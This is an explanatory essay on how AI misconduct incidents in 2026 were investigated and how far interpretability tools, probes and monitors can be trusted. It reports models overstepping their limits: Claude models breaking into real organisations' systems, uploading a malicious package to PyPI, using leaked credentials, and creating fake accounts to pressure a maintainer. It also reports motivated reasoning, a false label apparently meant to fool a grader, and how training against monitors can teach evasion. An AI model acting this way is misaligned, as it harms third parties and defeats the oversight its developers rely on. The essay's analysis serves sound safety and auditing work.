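The transcript alone shows the broken rule and the false label, which is enough to reject the work, but it doesn't show why the model wrote the label. The model might have written it as a statement of intent and then failed to follow through, or it might have written it to fool the grader. A developer would address the first problem by training the model to follow instructions better, and the second by finding and fixing any graders that accept such labels.

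Anthropic's plain-language summary describes the model as thinking about how to avoid detection. That interpretation is reasonable, but the NLA's descriptions could also contain its own inference, since a false label would suggest deception to almost any reader. This case has no counterpart to the mismatched training pairs. Researchers could test the interpretation by varying the information about grading in the prompt and counting how often the false label appears. If the label disappeared when the prompt ruled out a grader, that would support the NLA's account.

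### Did Mythos 5 recognise the real internet?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

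Anthropic first said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Mythos 5 had written many times in its chain of thought that the targets were simulated. After a longer assessment, Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

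Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident separately to copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also added signs that the internet was real to the transcript, just before the point where the model committed to its plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it was about as likely as before to act outside the sandbox. It gave up the original route to PyPI only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

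The researchers then used an NLA and the template lens to look for doubts that the model had not written down.

| What they examined | Result | Possible meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens on sentences that called the environment simulated | Words such as "probably" were elevated at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text | Unwritten doubt | The difference is small, and single words are hard to interpret |
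| NLA on 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation | 44 (19%) had a signal that the environment was real | The model had registered that the internet was real | An NLA may call a payment page "real" because such pages usually are |
| NLA on 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless | 103 (4%) had repeated signs of rationalisation | The aim of finishing the task shaped the answers | The answers argued for continuing, and the NLA described the argument |

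Anthropic itself gives the last of these alternative explanations. It says the results are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. For the second row, the researchers excluded cases where the nearby text questioned whether the environment was simulated, so the NLA was not just repeating what the model had written. A useful comparison would be how often the same signal appears when the environment really is a simulation.

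The assessment includes a comparison of this kind for another model, an internal research model that broke into third-party systems. Researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it would do. The NLA showed repeated signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, but this question produced at most 15 such answers. If the true rate were the same in both groups, 15 answers would contain no signal about half the time (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48), so the comparison is weak evidence of a difference unless Anthropic drew many more such answers from its other questions.

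Interpretability analyses had given some warning before the incidents came to light. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that these analyses indicated it was aware that such actions were transgressive. But the company says its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe.

### What the logs could and couldn't show

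The logs contained every harmful action, but Mythos 5's written reasoning made those actions easy to misjudge. When Anthropic ran the transcript through a monitor built on another Claude model, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as if they had no real consequences. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

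Anthropic's probe classifiers for cyberattacks did much better, flagging more than 40 percent of turns in each of the three main transcripts. However, they detect hacking whether or not the target is real. The full classifiers reacted to the instructions alone, so they would have stopped a legitimate test as well. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the logs were enough to identify a likely cause. The model wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Making the company look more real by adding a business registration record hardly changed how often the model acted against it. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69 to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The researchers needed only to edit text to establish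 that the model's behaviour depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission.

Anthropic did not find the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning with any method. It searched the training records and found milder examples, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, but these did not become more common during training. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused bad behaviour by saying it was in a simulation. Many of these episodes were computer-use tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. They plausibly contributed to the biased reasoning, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence linking the mismatched pairs to the language fault.

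### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during tests by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

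AISI could not tell at first whether the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, eSecurity Planet reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The institute then investigated using the model's full chain of thought, direct questions and edited transcripts, none of which requires access to activations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

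With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic found something similar in its own incident.

These experiments are stronger evidence than any of the NLA readings of a gap between the model's statements and its actions. But they don't show what the model represented while it was attacking, because a question about harm prompts it to consider harm, perhaps for the first time. In many of the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned harm to real people or systems. A reliable internal reading could show whether they had represented the danger at all. Current NLAs aren't reliable enough to settle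 this, but white-box methods might eventually answer such questions better than any others.

### Investigating Hugging Face without the main model

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the machine-learning site Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

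The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run the kinds of experiments that had been most informative about Mythos 5, such as changing one piece of evidence and seeing whether the model still attacked. Nobody could recompute the model's activations without the weights, and METR does not list activations among its main data sources.

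The agents still often wrote in the transcripts that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so the investigators didn't need an NLA to find out whether the agents recognised this. The transcripts could not show whether the reasons the agents gave were the real causes of their behaviour. The agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

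The investigators checked that their data was nearly complete. OpenAI first supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that the agents in its data wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. However, many transcripts lacked short passages, and at least 7 percent contained some faked records of tool use. Such defects would also matter for white-box work, because activations recomputed from a log may be wrong if the log differs from what the model processed.

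There was so much text that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, although about 5 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol. Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### The case for letting outsiders in

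Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack on PyPI, so anyone can check what the model did and wrote. But nobody outside the company can check the figures from the NLA or the template lens without the model's weights. The same is true of any closed model unless its developer grants access. Without that access, outsiders have to rely on the company that built the model, chose the tools and decided which results to publish. Anthropic's July explanation shows that a developer's first account can be wrong even when the developer is willing to correct it.

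*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors deeper access. Auditors with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can attack it more effectively, study how it works and train it further. If they can also see training data and internal documents, they can examine how the developer made the model.

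Later evidence supports some parts of this case better than others. In AISI's sandbagging game, training the models on a correct answer revealed more than reading their activations. Explaining the language fault required access to the training data. By contrast, NLA readings added little to the main conclusions about Mythos 5. Similarly, according to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to test their influence, but its reported requests don't include reading activations.

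### Security, secrecy and consent

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person or computer with access adds another opportunity for theft. Outside testing can also be dangerous. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that one outside partner had built, and AISI's happened on AISI's own systems. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off in each case. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models this way.

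Trade secrets are a second concern, which outsiders will find harder to assess. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited unedited excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report had more than 100, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. That statement is valuable because METR saw the unredacted material. METR also acknowledges that its drafting and redaction choices were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would face less of this pressure.

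Transcripts of real attacks can contain third parties' secrets, such as victims' personal data and passwords. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts of AISI's incident, while a larger group received redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

METR has a broader agreement with Anthropic to investigate the company's own four incidents. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. This should allow a more thorough investigation than the six days at OpenAI, although Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention activations.

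All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, which can change from one model to the next. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent in certain circumstances, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It gives no such right to METR or AISI. The article doesn't mention activations, but "technical means" could plausibly include them.

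Outsiders could check internal readings without taking a copy of the weights. An investigator working at the developer's offices could choose the transcripts, tokens and comparison cases, and have staff run the NLA or probe on the developer's computers. For the Mythos 5 incident, that would let METR measure how often the NLA labels a simulated environment "real". The investigator would still need to confirm that the staff had used the right model and returned every result, for instance by watching the runs and repeating a random sample.

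## How far a clean reading can be trusted

An outside investigator could confirm that a developer ran its tools properly and that they found nothing, but it is harder to confirm that there was nothing to find. When a tool does find something, people can often check it by other means, as Anthropic did when it found the mismatched training pairs behind Claude's Russian replies. A clean reading gives them nothing specific to check. It is evidence of safety only if the tool would probably have given a different reading for a flawed model.

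A search can easily miss something even when it doesn't involve activations. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

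The larger scan is much more reassuring, mainly because it covered far more. Finding the four known incidents again is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it may seem.

### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a tool misses a fraction m of all flaws. If its misses are independent, the chance that it finds every one of n flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent bound is the value of m at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

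m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flaws found, with none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A scan that misses half of all incidents could therefore still score four out of four. Anthropic's scan probably did far better than that, but the reason to think so is that break-ins leave conspicuous traces, not that the scan scored four out of four.

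No tool has come close to finding the flaw in all 56 AuditBench models. If one did, that would be evidence that its miss rate is below about 5 percent. Even this estimate would be optimistic, because the collection has only 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways, and a tool that recognises flattery in one model may well recognise it in the other three. If recognising a behaviour in one model always meant recognising it in the other three, there would be only 14 independent tests, and the bound would be 19 percent. Neither figure would apply to flaws of a different kind, such as those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

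An auditor also wants to know how likely a model is to be flawed after it has passed. That depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand (p) and on the share of harmless models that the tool clears (c):

chance of a flaw after a clean result = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being flawed before it is checked. A clean report from a tool that misses 5 percent of flaws and never flags a harmless model lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with an NLA but no training data found the planted objective at most 15 percent of the time. With a miss rate of 85 percent, a clean report lowers the chance only from 10 to 8.6 percent, even if the agents never flag a harmless model. If they also flagged 15 percent of harmless models, which the game didn't test, a clean report would not lower the chance at all.

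### Three forecasts from 2025

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei argued that judging a deceptive model by its behaviour is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, because the model would try to look honest. He hoped instead for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems through training, and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worried that extremely capable AI might arrive before such scans were ready, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

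Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, researchers had found about 3 percent of the concepts at best.

The longer bet stays open until at least 2030. The 2027 goal looks very ambitious given the auditing game results. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei also hoped looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. Anthropic's cascade of a probe and a classifier has made some progress towards this, although the probe detects dangerous exchanges without explaining how jailbreaks work.

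Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expected the mechanistic programme to fail. His co-written essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't forecast by tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave most of that information out. It is likely to lose the unusual cases that general patterns don't cover, which are often the dangerous ones.

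Hendrycks also pointed to several disappointments. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months identifying the components of its Chinchilla model that handled a single task, but those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The saliency maps are the most useful warning for auditors, because a tool that gives much the same output for a trained model and a partly random one can't show that either is safe.

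The argument from size works better against complete explanations than against detection. An auditor may need only a yes or no, and DeepMind's linear probe identified harmful prompts almost perfectly without explaining anything else about the model. Hendrycks would probably accept this, since he recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual components. Events have partly supported him, as three leading companies use probes, which read such patterns, and DeepMind and Anthropic have put less emphasis on complete explanations. But his preferred methods can miss unusual cases too, as the probes trained on instructed lies did. His judgement that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" also now seems too harsh, because an attribution graph gave Anthropic a better explanation than deception for why Claude reported 491.

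Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, used to agree with Amodei that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025 he explained why he no longer did. He argued that people who distrust behavioural tests because a model could fake its behaviour often fail to apply the same scrutiny to internal tools. Those tools have errors even when a model isn't hiding anything. It is especially hard to show that something is absent, because even if 99 percent of a model were understood, nobody knows whether deception could depend on the remaining 1 percent.

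Nanda predicted that, barring a breakthrough, neither internal nor behavioural methods would be highly reliable against AI much smarter than people, though he was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show that it misses no more than 0.1 percent of flaws, a tool would have to catch every flaw in a test of about 3,000 independent ones.

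One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could avoid the problem of the unexplained remainder by running only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations covered only small parts of a model, and accounted for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of those parts.

Nothing published in 2026 comes near the reliability Nanda had in mind. His view that reading the chain of thought was an easier way to make progress is now less secure, because newer models can leave more out. Questioning may work well on model organisms because researchers put little effort into polishing what those models say, whereas companies train their chatbots extensively to sound friendly and honest. If so, internal readings could be relatively more useful on real products, but experiments have yet to settle this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage for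 behaviours that nobody had planted, but these were mostly odd mistakes, not things a company had trained its model to avoid admitting.

### When two monitors miss the same things

Nanda still saw a use for internal tools as one part of a collection of imperfect safeguards, provided that they make different errors from the others. The arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions. A monitor that reads its chain of thought misses 100 of them, and a probe also misses 100. The share that gets past both is:

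joint miss rate = text monitor's miss rate × share of those misses that the probe also misses

Suppose a text monitor and a probe each miss 10 percent of the 1,000 actions they should catch. If their errors are independent, the probe misses 10 of the 100 actions that got past the text monitor, and the joint miss rate is 1 percent. If the probe misses 50 of those 100, the joint rate is 5 percent. Testing the monitors separately would not distinguish these cases, because each monitor misses 10 percent overall in both.

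Monitors can share errors because their developers trained them on the same examples, or because some harmful actions are hard to recognise. A probe and a text monitor use different information, so their scores may be less correlated, as Anthropic found in its jailbreak tests. But low correlation isn't always a good sign, since two tools that gave random answers would also be uncorrelated. Developers need to know how often one monitor catches what the other misses.

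Measuring how often both monitors miss the same harmful action takes many examples. If the text monitor misses 10 of 100 known harmful actions and the probe catches all 10, the probe could still miss up to 26 percent of the actions that the text monitor misses, by the same formula as before. To show directly that fewer than 1 percent of harmful actions get past both, a developer would need about 300 independent examples with no joint misses. Even this assumes that future harmful actions will resemble the examples, whereas a model trying to avoid detection would favour actions that both monitors miss.

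### Why training on a monitor's verdicts can spoil it

Suppose a model cheats on 100 training tasks and a monitor catches it on 80. If the developer penalises the model for those 80, the other 20 still earn a reward, so training discourages the cheating that the monitor detects and may reinforce the rest. When the monitor later flags almost nothing, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may now cheat only in ways that the monitor misses. The monitor's old catch rate of 80 percent no longer applies, because training has changed the mix of cheating on which it was measured.

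Models can be trained to defeat monitors that read activations as well as monitors that read text.

When researchers trained models using lie detectors' verdicts, some models became more honest and others became better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies and when training strongly penalized drifting away from the original model. A detector that misses most uninstructed lies, like the one in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, would be a poor candidate for this kind of training. Even with a good detector, the developer needs other evidence to tell honesty from evasion.

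The usual precaution is to keep a monitor's verdicts, and ideally whatever the monitor reads, away from the grader that scores the model in training. A grader that receives only the final answer can't directly reward the model for leaving something out of its reasoning. Developers can still use a monitor to find a problem and then correct the data or faulty task that caused it. They can also reserve one monitor for final checks and not give the people who design the training access to it.

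Such barriers can fail in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists disclosures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including considerable exposure of models' chains of thought to grading pressure. A model whose grader reads its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Activations are less exposed to this pressure because ordinary graders don't read them. That is a good reason to keep internal monitors out of training while activations are still fairly unaffected by this pressure.

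A monitor can also influence a model without contributing to a training score. A developer might keep training new versions until one passes the monitor. If every version is flawed and the monitor misses each flaw with an independent chance of 10 percent, a flawed version will pass within ten attempts 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The developer has then selected a model that the monitor misreads. A developer can reduce this risk by finding out why each version failed before training another, and by counting the failed versions when judging the one that passed.

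Research on a model's internals can also help attackers remove its safeguards. Developers therefore have to weigh the benefit of open publication, which lets outsiders check a tool's error rate, against the risk of misuse.

### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026, including an unreleased one that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm on average, and that monitoring and isolation would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

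Anthropic also argued that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gave four reasons, each weaker than the conclusion. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each made such misalignment "unlikely". Its knowledge of the training it had used and its experience with training deliberately designed to cause misalignment each made it "somewhat unlikely".

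Like monitors, several weak reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail at once. If Anthropic's tests can't detect a certain flaw, both earlier and current models with that flaw would look fine, and two of the four reasons would be wrong because of the same blind spot. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

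Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

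The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

If limited capability is the main reason for calling a risk low, the risk has to be reassessed for each more capable model. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous aim that an audit missed, and a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.05 percent. If a more capable successor raises the second probability to 50 percent, the overall risk becomes 2.5 percent, even though the audit is as good as before. The only way to make the risk low again without restricting the model is to get much better at ruling out dangerous aims. METR's review covers models from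 July, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning.

METR's reviews of a different risk, that AI might greatly speed up research and development, show a similar gap between conclusions and the arguments for them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public information for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

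Improvements in behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. An internal reading that showed such awareness would help explain the improvement, but current tools can miss it, so a reading that showed none would help much less.

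### When an imperfect second source is worth having

A weak tool can still be useful. If a text monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and a probe catches only 30 percent of those, the joint miss rate falls to 7 percent. A probe costs very little to run, so adding one could be well worth it, unless spending the same money on the text monitor would lower the miss rate further.

A weak monitor can also be effective against a model that misbehaves repeatedly. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). This doesn't help if the model uses the same undetectable method every time, or if the first attempt does irreversible damage. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and a weak monitor is much more useful against the reversible ones.

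The extra evidence must also improve the final judgement. NLA descriptions made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at predicting the effects of edited prompts, although it could in principle have ignored them. People and AI agents both find it hard to ignore plausible evidence, so a developer should test the whole process, including whoever makes the decision, with and without the new tool.

A developer could still lose the benefit by becoming less careful. In the probe example, the number of harmful actions that escape detection falls by 30 percent. If the developer then gives its agents so much more freedom that they attempt 50 percent more harmful actions, 5 percent more will escape detection than before it added the probe (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05).
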